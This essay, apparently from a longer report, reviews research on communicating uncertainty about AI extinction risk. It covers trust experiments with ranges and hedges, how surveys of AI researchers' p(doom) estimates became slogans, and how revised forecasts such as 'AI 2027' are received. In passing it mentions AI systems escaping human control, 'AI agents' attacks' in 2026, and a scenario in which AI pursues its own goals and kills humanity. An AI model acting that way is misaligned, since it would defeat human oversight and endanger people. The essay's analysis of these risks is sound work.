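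People understood the overall evidence better when the text said in plain language how sure the researchers were. In the United States, 37% of those who read this language correctly understood how uncertain the benefit was, compared with 21% of those who read a text without it. In Norway, the figures were 53% and 42%. A standard vocabulary that medical reviewers use to grade evidence helped in the United States but not in Norway.

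These results are consistent with the vague warning's poor performance. Stating only that something is uncertain reduces trust, but explaining how much is known can help readers understand. A communicator can give a range and also explain how much is known, since most readers won't get everything they need from the range.

### Twelve countries and a one-week forecast

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested a frightening subject, COVID-19, which is somewhat closer to AI catastrophe than British unemployment is. Between March and May 2020 they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in this number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague warning of uncertainty lowered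 it by 0.26. The range had no significant effect on trust in the people who produced the number, but the warning lowered that trust by 0.12.

Their second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, included a forecast. Some participants read that about 555 people a day had died of COVID-19 in the past week (range 439 to 698). Others read that about 591 a day were expected to die in the coming week (range 371 to 1,081). Participants generally found the forecast less certain than the count, but they didn't trust it less. Adding the range didn't lower trust in the number or its source. The vague warning lowered trust in the number, from 4.12 to 3.76, but not in the source.

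This is the best evidence here that giving a range for a claim about the future doesn't reduce trust, but people who saw the range rated the numbers no more uncertain than people who saw the number alone. They may not have taken in the uncertainty, which could partly explain why their trust didn't fall. Kerr and colleagues also cite an experiment with the opposite result, in which people who saw future COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

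Studies typically find that stating uncertainty has no effect on trust in the source. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect, and 23 of the studies found none individually. Most of the studies used invented situations with no real communicator. A participant who rates an unnamed scientist once, after reading a paragraph, may react quite differently from a viewer who has followed a speaker for years or already dislikes her.

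### Listeners who already have a view

An average effect of zero could also hide opposite reactions. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*. They asked 601 Americans how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were, then had them read that the vaccines either were or weren't linked to Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis. Some texts also said the finding was uncertain and explained why. In a second experiment, they asked 1,001 Americans about extreme weather, then told them that hurricanes in the United States either had or hadn't become more frequent since 1900.

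Admitting uncertainty lowered people's trust in the information and its source when the evidence fitted what they already believed, and raised it when the evidence conflicted with their beliefs. People who believed that extreme weather had increased trusted a report of more hurricanes less if it admitted uncertainty, but trusted a report of no increase more if it did. People who doubted the increase showed the opposite pattern, so the effect isn't limited to one political side. In the hurricane experiment, prior belief no longer predicted trust when the text admitted uncertainty. The vaccine results were less consistent. When Dries and colleagues analysed the two versions of the text separately, the pattern appeared only among people who had read that there was no link.

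Their explanation is that uncertainty changes how well the evidence seems to fit readers' views. An unwelcome finding bothers readers less when the scientist says it may be wrong, and a welcome one satisfies them less.

The immigration experiment found no such pattern. Dries and colleagues suggest that its message wasn't controversial enough, since readers of any political view can accept a count of migrants. A claim that AI could kill everyone is much more like their vaccine and hurricane claims, because accepting or rejecting it means taking a side. If the pattern holds for AI, a worried audience would trust a hedged warning less than an unhedged one, and a sceptical audience would trust it more. A campaigner who rehearses in front of worried colleagues would then see that hedging lowers their trust, but not that it raises trust among sceptics.

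People also accepted uncertainty they didn't like. Participants who believed that vaccines were safe trusted the report of no link less when it was hedged than when it was stated plainly, but they still became more willing to believe that there was a link. The hedge would look like a failure in a survey that measured only trust, even though these readers had taken in the uncertainty.

### Kinds of hedge

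A hedge is a word or remark that limits a claim. Gretton and Mastroianni distinguish single-word hedges, such as "might", from caveats about the evidence, such as a remark that the sample was small.

Hedging with a single word mostly does no harm. Several studies of claims about cancer, vaccines and masks found that it didn't affect trust in the source. In one experiment, "sort of" gave people a worse impression of the communicator only if they scored lower on scientific reasoning, and "may" didn't have this effect. But readers ignored "an estimated", so a word that does no harm may also go unnoticed.

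Acknowledging the limits of research can make scientists and journalists seem more trustworthy. In one study, college students read news articles about cancer research, including one on whether lycopene, a substance in tomatoes, prevents prostate cancer. When the scientist who did the research acknowledged its limits, students rated both the scientist and the journalist as more trustworthy, and their ratings of expertise didn't fall. When the researchers repeated the study with people in shopping malls, only the journalist was rated as more trustworthy.

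A caveat is more likely to reduce trust when it undermines the claim itself. In a German study, a scientist put the prevalence of long COVID at 13%, then said the result was "of limited significance". People could reasonably wonder why he had given the number at all. They trusted him less than a scientist who didn't hedge, though they rated the two the same on competence and integrity.

Saying that uncertainty is unavoidable doesn't seem to restore the trust that uncertain language loses. In one study, people in Spain read about an invented flu outbreak and its vaccine, described in either certain or uncertain language. Uncertain language lowered trust in the health ministry, and adding that "in life, we never have perfect knowledge of any health risks" didn't restore it. Something similar probably happens when a speaker on AI risk says that the future is always hard to predict. Her listeners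 already know that, and it doesn't explain why this particular forecast is hard.

In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) found that uncertain wording makes science posts spread less. Surveys of trust wouldn't detect this effect, because people might trust a careful post as much as a bold one but be less likely to see it.

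### When experts disagree

Most of the studies on expert disagreement that Gretton and Mastroianni collect are discouraging. Conflicting research findings about jogging or milk made readers view health research more negatively. Conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer reduced trust in scientists, and reduced it more when researchers or findings contradicted each other than when one source changed its advice.

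How a speaker describes disagreement among experts affects trust. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* discusses research on a supposed link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. People found sources less credible when half the experts asserted the link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. The public knows equally little about aluminium in both cases, but two confident camps suggest that some of the experts are incompetent or biased, while experts who agree that they don't know at least seem aware of the limits of their knowledge.

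Gretton and Mastroianni advise presenting experts as united only where they really agree. In a discussion of AI risk, "Researchers agree that nobody can prove a superintelligence would be safe" may be easier to trust than "researchers are divided over extinction", but it would mislead people if it hid the fact that some researchers think the danger is negligible. Even real agreement can backfire. In one study, greater expert consensus reduced support for environmental policy among people who distrusted scientists, perhaps because it looked like collusion.

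It can also help to say who disagrees and what they know. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, people rated their trust in a scientist whose claim someone else disputed. Average trust was 5.83 when the critic was an expert in the field and 6.54 when the critic's expertise was unrelated. Trust was slightly higher when the critic had a vested interest (6.32) than when the critic had none (6.05). Only people with greater scientific literacy took these differences into account, so a speaker who wants everyone to weigh a critic's expertise would have to explain it. She should also state the expertise and interests of the people on her own side, many of whom run or work for AI companies.

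Governments can make recommendations even when experts disagree. In one study, Canadians read about experts who disagreed over a fictional micro-organism in tap water. They trusted the government marginally more when it called the organism a potential risk and recommended precautions.

### From unemployment figures to extinction

A speaker who warns of extinction faces all three kinds of uncertainty at once. Nobody knows how to check what a very capable system would want, leading scientists disagree, and her own estimate might range from 5% to 40%. Most of the experiments tested only one kind of uncertainty, and nearly all the experiments on ranges used measured quantities.

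Her range also differs from a statistician's. The unemployment range came from a survey, and another statistician with the same data could check it, whereas hers describes how unsure she is. If she instead takes the lowest and highest answers from a group of experts and reports "1% to 50%", she is presenting disagreement as if it were imprecision. An audience might mistake the range for an ordinary margin of error, or recognise the dispute and react as people usually do to disputes.

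An AI estimate of 5% to 40% would be proportionally narrower than one of the ranges used in these experiments. The top of that AI range is eight times its bottom, while the news story about falling unemployment gave a range of 17,000 to 215,000, whose top is nearly 13 times its bottom. Trust in the story held up when the estimate came first.

There are better reasons for caution. Recchia and colleagues note that sources have lost credibility when the uncertainty was very large or when they described the evidence as low in quality, and a frank account of extinction forecasts might have to do both. In an experiment on the side effects of an acne drug, giving a range made the source less credible than giving a single number. A fairly narrow range reduced the credibility of a drug company but not that of a local clinician. Campaigners and AI executives may be more like the drug company than like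 the anonymous civil servants in the British studies.

The evidence applies well to AI test results such as METR's time horizons, because these are measurements with calculated margins of error. For estimates of extinction risk, it supports only a cautious guess that giving a range will do the speaker little harm.

### One claim in three formats

Suppose the speaker's honest estimate is 20%, with a range of 5% to 40%. She could state it in three ways:

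1. **Number alone:** "There's a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone."
2. **Number with a range:** "I'd put the chance that AI kills everyone at 20%, but anything from 5% to 40% seems reasonable to me."
3. **Number with a vague warning:** "There's a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone, though there's some uncertainty about that and it could be higher or lower."

Listeners who hear only the number will probably trust it at least as much as in the other versions, and they may take it for a measurement. The range should make them somewhat less sure of the figure and slightly reduce their trust in it, but it should barely affect their trust in her. That matches Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people don't mind advisers who give ranges. Many listeners still won't grasp how wide her range is.

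The vague warning should lower trust in the figure the most, and it may slightly lower trust in the speaker. Listeners learn almost nothing from it, because any uncertain estimate could be higher or lower. The vaccine and hurricane experiments suggest that people who already dismiss AI risk might prefer the warning to the number alone, but the texts in those experiments also gave a reason for the uncertainty.

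The range is the best of the three, and she could improve it by explaining it:

"I'd put the chance that AI kills everyone at 20%, but anything from 5% to 40% seems reasonable to me. The range is very wide because nobody has been able to test a system far more capable than people. Some leading researchers think the risk is close to zero."

The second sentence identifies the gap in knowledge and explains how to read the range. The last sentence reveals a disagreement, which may make listeners trust her somewhat less. She should include it anyway, because a listener deciding how seriously to take the 20% would want to know. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* warns that unjustified certainty can backfire when people meet conflicting information, so leaving out the disagreement could lose her more trust later.

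## Probabilities and expert surveys in public messages

Until September 2026, p(doom) was mostly a number that AI researchers quoted to one another. That month, Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a lab such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Most other people heard a safety warning, as if Boeing's head of safety had said before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

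Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief, since there are no past AI catastrophes to count. It means he thinks extinction is at least as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Another researcher could look at the same evidence and say 1% without either of them having made a calculation error.

### Outcome, date and policy

Listeners can't interpret a probability of AI catastrophe unless they know what counts as a catastrophe, what period the estimate covers, and what the speaker assumes governments and companies will do.

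Speakers who give probabilities for AI risk have very different outcomes in mind. According to Axios, Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% is for extinction, while Dario Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. In a 2026 MIT study, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, or more than $100 billion in losses, which a single hurricane can cause. "Experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" would be a fair summary of the study, but it would mislead anyone who had just read Hubinger's post. The panel was also far from a cross-section of AI researchers, since *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*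 (2026) records that 269 of the 272 had worked on AI risk for at least two years.

It is easy to misstate the period a probability covers. Hubinger said "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. In the summary that opens the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Anthropic researchers put the chance above 10% "this decade", which can be read as ending in 2030, although the article itself gets the date right. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years, only about four of the ten percentage points would fall before the end of 2030.

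Estimates also depend on what the speaker expects people to do about the danger. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two figures besides Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because Williams's figure is conditional, his overall estimate could be lower than Irving's. If he thought regulation or a slowdown had an even chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40% (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10%).

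Low estimates can contain hidden assumptions too. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* suggested that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or curb the technology. An official who cited such a forecast as a reason not to regulate would undermine it, because the low estimate depends on regulation. The MIT study dealt with this by also estimating each risk with cost-effective precautions in place. Under that assumption, only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%.

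### How a questionnaire became a slogan

One person's estimate is easy to dismiss, so campaigners often cite surveys. Their best-known claim is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) brought it to a mass audience that March in a New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. They asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane after half the engineers who built it had given it a 10% chance of crashing, and wrote that a survey had questioned "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". In a talk quoted in BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go*, Harris said half of AI researchers see this chance of extinction "from our inability to control AI".

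AI Impacts ran the survey in the summer of 2022. It emailed about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) replied. It chose them for their publications, whether or not they worked for a leading company. The slogan could be based on any of three survey questions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the wording of these questions, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the number of answers.

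| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI having an "extremely bad" long-run effect, "e.g. human extinction" | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |

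A median of 10% means that at least half the answers were 10% or more, so Harris's talk fits the question about losing control, which 162 people answered. The essay referred to extinction or disempowerment "from future A.I. systems", which is closer to the question about AI advances, where the median was only 5%. The slogan is also close to the results of the question about long-run effects, where 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. But 25% gave it no chance, so a company could have produced an equally selective slogan from the same answers.

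Describing the survey's result as the probability of "extinction" also overstates it, because the survey's "disempowerment" covers a future in which people are alive but have permanently lost control. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. Headlines often omit disempowerment, as in Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is more careful. Its *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes the words "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" and gives the correct figure of 48%, though it implies that all 738 respondents answered that question.

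Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* rejected the slogan and recommended a fact-check by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Critics often object that hardly anyone answered the extinction questions. Grace replies that the survey gave each question to a random group of respondents to keep the questionnaire short. In 2023, 96% of the people who saw a typical question answered it. A random group of 162 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, but it isn't biased.

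Nonresponse is a bigger problem. If half of the 17% who replied see a 10% chance, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anything from 8.5% to 91.5%. Grace has good evidence that that share isn't near either extreme. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median as everyone else, 5%, so that median can't have come from a keen, worried minority.

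Some researchers do skip surveys because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". The article also objects that some questions required respondents to assume that machines will outperform people at every task. That is true of the question about long-run effects, but the extinction questions include no such assumption.

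A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worries them, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports "a very different story". Grace points out that only 4% of those invited took part. Asking researchers about their worries also doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is, since a researcher who gives it a 5% chance may still worry more about misinformation.

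### A median of 5% and a mean of 16%

In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, 1,321 answered the question about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A company could therefore say that researchers put the risk at one in twenty, while a campaigner could use the same answers to say one in six.

The median is the middle answer, while the mean is the total divided by the number of answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.3%. The two highest answers contribute 120 of the 163 points in the total. Nobody can answer less than zero, so an unworried researcher can lower the mean only slightly, but a very worried one can raise it a lot. If the person who said 80% had said 99%, the mean would rise to 18.2% and the median would stay at 5%.

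Both averages are legitimate. The median describes a typical researcher, while the mean gives everyone's estimate equal weight, which makes sense if the worried minority might be right. But speakers shouldn't present either as a verdict the researchers reached together. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) does this when it says that "overall, they put the odds at around five percent". No average conveys a disagreement as wide as the one between Roman Yampolskiy, who says 99%, and Yann LeCun, who says effectively zero (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) instead charts every person's answer to the 2022 survey, lined up in order.

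The median can also jump, because people prefer round numbers. Few would answer 7%, so the median tends to go straight from 5% to 10%. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace suggested that this might explain an oddity in the 2022 results. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one form of it, yet the question about it had the higher median. The 2023 survey found the same oddity in much larger groups, with means of 19.4% for losing control and 16.2% for AI in general. Chance would rarely produce a gap that size in groups that large, so the wording probably affected the answers. AI Impacts had already offered the explanation that people tend to find a specific story more believable than a general one.

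### The surveys published in 2026

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, that 10% replied, and that 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about AI advances, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. A claim that researchers' estimate of the risk had doubled since 2023 would be true of the median, but the mean rose by only two percentage points.

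When the team pooled the 1,489 answers to all three extinction questions, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The old slogan is therefore roughly right about the people who answered this survey, as long as it includes disempowerment. It is less reliable as a claim about AI researchers in general, because nine in ten of those invited didn't reply and researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less, are probably underrepresented. The answers also predate the AI agents' attacks of 2026.

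People who join a sample because they care about the subject give much higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median answer at a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard was in the 40% to 60% band before the discussion began. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, in which Irving compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Palisade Research, the non-profit that organised the interviews, admits that it found people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders are frightened, but they can't show how many.

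AI researchers are experts in AI, but nothing suggests that they are unusually good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to address this by asking AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public specific questions, then measuring how accurate their answers are. In late spring 2026 it asked its panels about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, roughly 800 million people. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, uses these panels to address whether AI will kill everyone, and concludes that it probably won't but that the odds are still worrying. The panels' estimates aren't comparable with AI Impacts' figures because the two cover different outcomes. The panels' question includes a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity even if everyone else recovers. It excludes a permanent loss of control that kills no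 one, which AI Impacts counts.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) presents the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to AI Impacts' question. The models' agreement with researchers adds little independent confirmation, because such models learn from enormous amounts of published text, which probably includes reports of the surveys.

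### "Unlikely" and other probability words

Some speakers describe risk in words instead of numbers. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). One reader could take "meaningful risk" to mean 2% and another 40%, and both could believe they agreed with him.

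AI Impacts has not always defined "unlikely" the same way. On a question in its 2022 survey, "unlikely" meant 21% to 40%, and anything lower was "quite unlikely". On a 2023 question, "unlikely" meant 10% to 40%, so it included a 15% chance, which would have been "quite unlikely" on the 2022 question.

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, tried to solve this problem by defining its words. In its reports, "very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. David Budescu and colleagues tested how people in 24 countries understood sentences that used this scale. Readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Putting the numeric range beside each word brought readers' interpretations closer to the definitions and helped them distinguish between the terms.

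By the IPCC's definitions, the 2023 median of 5% would be "very unlikely". Many readers would probably imagine a higher figure if they saw only that phrase. They might also take it to mean that they needn't worry, which doesn't follow when the outcome is extinction. Saying "very unlikely, about 5%" would reduce the confusion about the figure, but a speaker would still have to explain why a 5% risk of extinction matters.

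### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to giving officials these numbers at all. Forecasters have no past cases of extinction by AI to draw on. They also can't calculate its probability from a well-tested theory, as astronomers can for an asteroid impact, because it depends on human choices as well as physics. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think expressing it as a percentage makes speculation look like measurement. They accept that clear evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but argue that governments have to set priorities and don't give much attention to a risk, such as an alien invasion, merely because nobody can rule it out.

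*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* warns that if small changes in wording produce large changes in answers, even the average answer isn't an accurate guide. It cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question's format.

Grace agrees that the forecasts are rough but defends two uses of them. Many people used to assume that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys showed they were wrong. That conclusion holds whether the median is 5% or 10%. She also argues that every decision to speed up or regulate a technology is a bet on the future, so refusing to state a probability leaves officials relying on unacknowledged guesses. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, also defends assigning probabilities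 to rare and unique events.

A simplified example shows what she means by a bet. Suppose a safety rule would cost $50 billion and halve the risk of an AI catastrophe, and an official values preventing the catastrophe at $100 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.1%, because half of 0.1% of $100 trillion is $50 billion. If the official believes those figures but rejects the rule because nobody knows the probability, she is acting as if it were below 0.1%, and nobody can challenge that judgement because she hasn't stated it.

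The example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because the rule is worthwhile whether the risk is 1%, 5% or 20%, so the official doesn't need to know which figure is right. Another commenter on Hanania's post thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response. The exact figure matters only for closer decisions, such as whether to adopt a costly rule that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 7%. The 2023 survey's median is below that threshold and its mean is above it, so the decision would depend on which average the official used. The surveys are good enough to reject the assumption that the risk is zero, but not to settle a decision that close.

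### Reporting the spread

A communicator can avoid choosing an average by reporting how widely the answers vary. For the December 2024 survey, Hanania gives 1%, 10% and 25% as the estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the list. The outcome needs its full description, and the audience should hear how few people replied. The message can't give a date for the catastrophe, because the general question didn't set one. Citing experts seems to change people's own estimates only slightly, so the speaker probably gives up little persuasive power by including the researchers who aren't worried. She could say:

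In a December 2024 survey, researchers who publish at leading AI conferences estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. A quarter of those who answered put it at 1% or less, and half put it at 10% or more, including a quarter who put it at 25% or more. Only one in ten of those invited replied.

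## Forecasts that have to be revised

AI Impacts' general question about extinction sets no date, so nothing that happens next year can prove an answer wrong. A forecaster who names a year gives people something to plan around, but she will probably have to change the year as evidence comes in. Her audience may then trust her less, even if the new forecast is better.

### Why a revision costs credibility

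Some loss of trust is reasonable when a prediction fails. Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be a good forecaster, whose predictions come true as often as she says they will, or a bluffer, whose predictions come true half the time whatever number she gives. The speaker gives an event a 90% chance, and it doesn't happen. A good forecaster would miss 10% of such predictions and a bluffer 50%, so the listener should lower the probability that she is a good forecaster from 50% to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. If she had said 60%, a good forecaster would have missed 40% of the time, and the probability would have fallen only to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.5), or 44%.

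The modest speaker also gains less from being right. A correct 90% prediction raises the listener's figure to 64%, but a correct 60% prediction raises it only to 55%. Sah and colleagues found the same pattern in their weight-guessing experiment, where confident advisers earned both the highest and the lowest credibility ratings.

Surprise can add to the loss. *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* (Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, 2024) argues that people react most strongly to news outside the range they expected. If a forecast changes to 2032, someone who had heard "2030" will notice, but someone who had heard "between 2028 and 2036" may feel that little has changed. Listeners may also suspect that a speaker who sounded certain was trying to mislead them.

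### Three experiments on vaccines

Eleonore Batteux and colleagues tested this in November 2020 for *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. They asked 328 UK adults to imagine a government representative announcing a new COVID-19 vaccine. In one version, he confirmed it was 60% effective and promised it would bring infections down. In the other, he said it was 50% to 70% effective, explained that the data didn't allow a more precise figure, and said it would "hopefully" bring infections down. All participants then read that, according to the best research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

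Both groups trusted the representative equally before the bad news. Trust then fell in both, but it ended 0.34 standard deviations lower among people who had heard the certain version. The hedged announcement was also wrong, since the true figure lay outside its range. The range may therefore have mattered less than the explanation or the softer promises, but Batteux and colleagues changed all of these at once and can't separate their effects.

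Hedging protected the speaker's reputation more clearly than it protected people's willingness to follow his advice. Their intention to get vaccinated fell further after the announcement made with certainty than after the hedged one, but the remaining gap between the groups, 0.20 standard deviations, wasn't statistically significant. The team had seen something similar with financial forecasts. When predicted returns failed to appear, investors thought less of forecasters who hadn't admitted uncertainty, but they didn't pull out of the investment.

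*When evidence changes* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2024) tested how trust in a health authority changes when its reassurance turns out to be false. The 800 participants read the authority's statement that a new vaccine had no link with inflammation of the heart muscle. The statement either expressed no uncertainty, expressed it without a reason, or gave one of two reasons for it, such as incomplete patient records. Participants then learned that new data did show a link. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty, and giving a reason did no apparent harm. Dries told Undark (*Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication*, 2024) that the setup was "very artificial" and that she still needed to test a representative sample.

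Stedtnitz and colleagues studied both the immediate drawback of giving a range with an estimate and its later benefit. In December 2020 they told UK participants, from a sample of 2,165, either that a vaccine was 90% effective or that it caused serious side effects in 2 of every 10,000 people. Some participants also saw a range (83% to 97%, or 1 to 6 in 10,000), with or without an explanation of why the figure was inexact. Later in the same survey, participants were told that new data from the manufacturer put the figure at the worse end of the range (83%, or 6 in 10,000).

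Before the update, seeing a range didn't make people less willing to have the vaccine. The only drawback was that people who saw a range for side effects with an explanation rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a seven-point scale, perhaps because the explanation mentioned that side effects might appear later. After the update, people who had seen a range for effectiveness were significantly more willing to have the vaccine than people who had seen only "90%". The result for side effects was similar but not quite significant. The researchers also asked participants how the new figure compared with their expectations.

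| What participants first read | Effectiveness was about as expected | Safety was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 11% | 36% |
| Number and range | 30% | 46% |
| Number, range and explanation | 32% | 48% |

The range made the bad news less surprising, but 59% of the people who saw it without an explanation still found the vaccine a little less effective than expected. Their answer was reasonable, since the manufacturer's best estimate had been 90%. Across the whole sample, willingness to have the vaccine fell by only 0.14 points after the update, and many participants had been keen on vaccination from the start.

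In all three experiments, the researchers revised one claim once, within a single session. AI forecasters may revise a date several times in a year, and Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on whether repeated statements of uncertainty affect trust. They do note that reminding people how often COVID-19 guidance had changed could lower experts' credibility, but less so if people had first read that change was expected and was a sign of scientific progress. An AI forecaster could easily take a similar precaution by saying, when she first gives a date, that she expects to change it.

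### False alarms

In the vaccine experiments, the news was reassuring at first and then got worse. A company that calls its AI safe and later has to withdraw the claim is in much the same position. Someone who moves a predicted AI catastrophe to a later year has the opposite problem, because the new date is good news but people may conclude that the original warning was a false alarm.

Suppose a weather forecaster issues a tornado warning each time the chance of a tornado is 20%. Even if she is perfectly calibrated, four in five of her warnings will be false alarms. After four false alarms in a row, a listener who heard only "tornado warning" will count four mistakes. If she had told him "20%" each time, he could work out that four misses in a row had a 41% chance of happening (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If she had said 90% each time, the chance of four misses would be one in 10,000, and he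 would be right to stop believing her.

Research on failed forecasts gives some support to stating the probability. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite experiments by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc in which weather forecasts that included uncertainty led people to take more precautions when they were needed and fewer when they weren't, and reduced the harm from forecast errors. In a study of intelligence forecasts that Batteux and colleagues review, people who learned that a terrorist attack had happened found forecasters more credible, and blamed them less, if the forecasters had expressed uncertainty. But a study of geological forecasts found no evidence that uncertain wording protected credibility after an unlikely event.

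These findings don't show how many false alarms people will accept before they stop taking precautions. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. The danger passes once a tornado misses a town, but an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened by the predicted year may still be coming. People in tornado country also see many warnings and can learn how reliable they are, while nobody can gain that experience with extinction.

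### How people heard "AI 2027"

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop from 2025 through 2027. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gave Kokotajlo's record as one reason to take the story seriously. It said that a reader who missed the date on his earlier post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, could have mistaken the post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland ranked first in a forecasting programme run by RAND.

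The story has AI becoming a superhuman coder, better than the best human programmers, in March 2027. The forecasters didn't think that this would probably have happened by then. Their story was faster than their median forecasts, where the median is the date by which they saw a 50% chance. The year in the title was closer to a mode, the single most likely year, and the two can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster spreads her probability like this:

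| When it happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% |
| 2029 | 12% |
| 2030 | 10% |
| Later or never | 38% |

Her mode is 2027 and her median is 2029. She could honestly call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 75% chance that it won't happen by the end of that year. Few people who see only the title would guess that.

The details of the story were less likely still. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team chose what seemed most likely on the main questions, then had to fill in specifics they knew were improbable. He thought they had given perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the story's AI systems develop. Each such detail lowers the chance that the whole account is right. Five independent details with a 50% chance each have about a 3% chance of all being correct.

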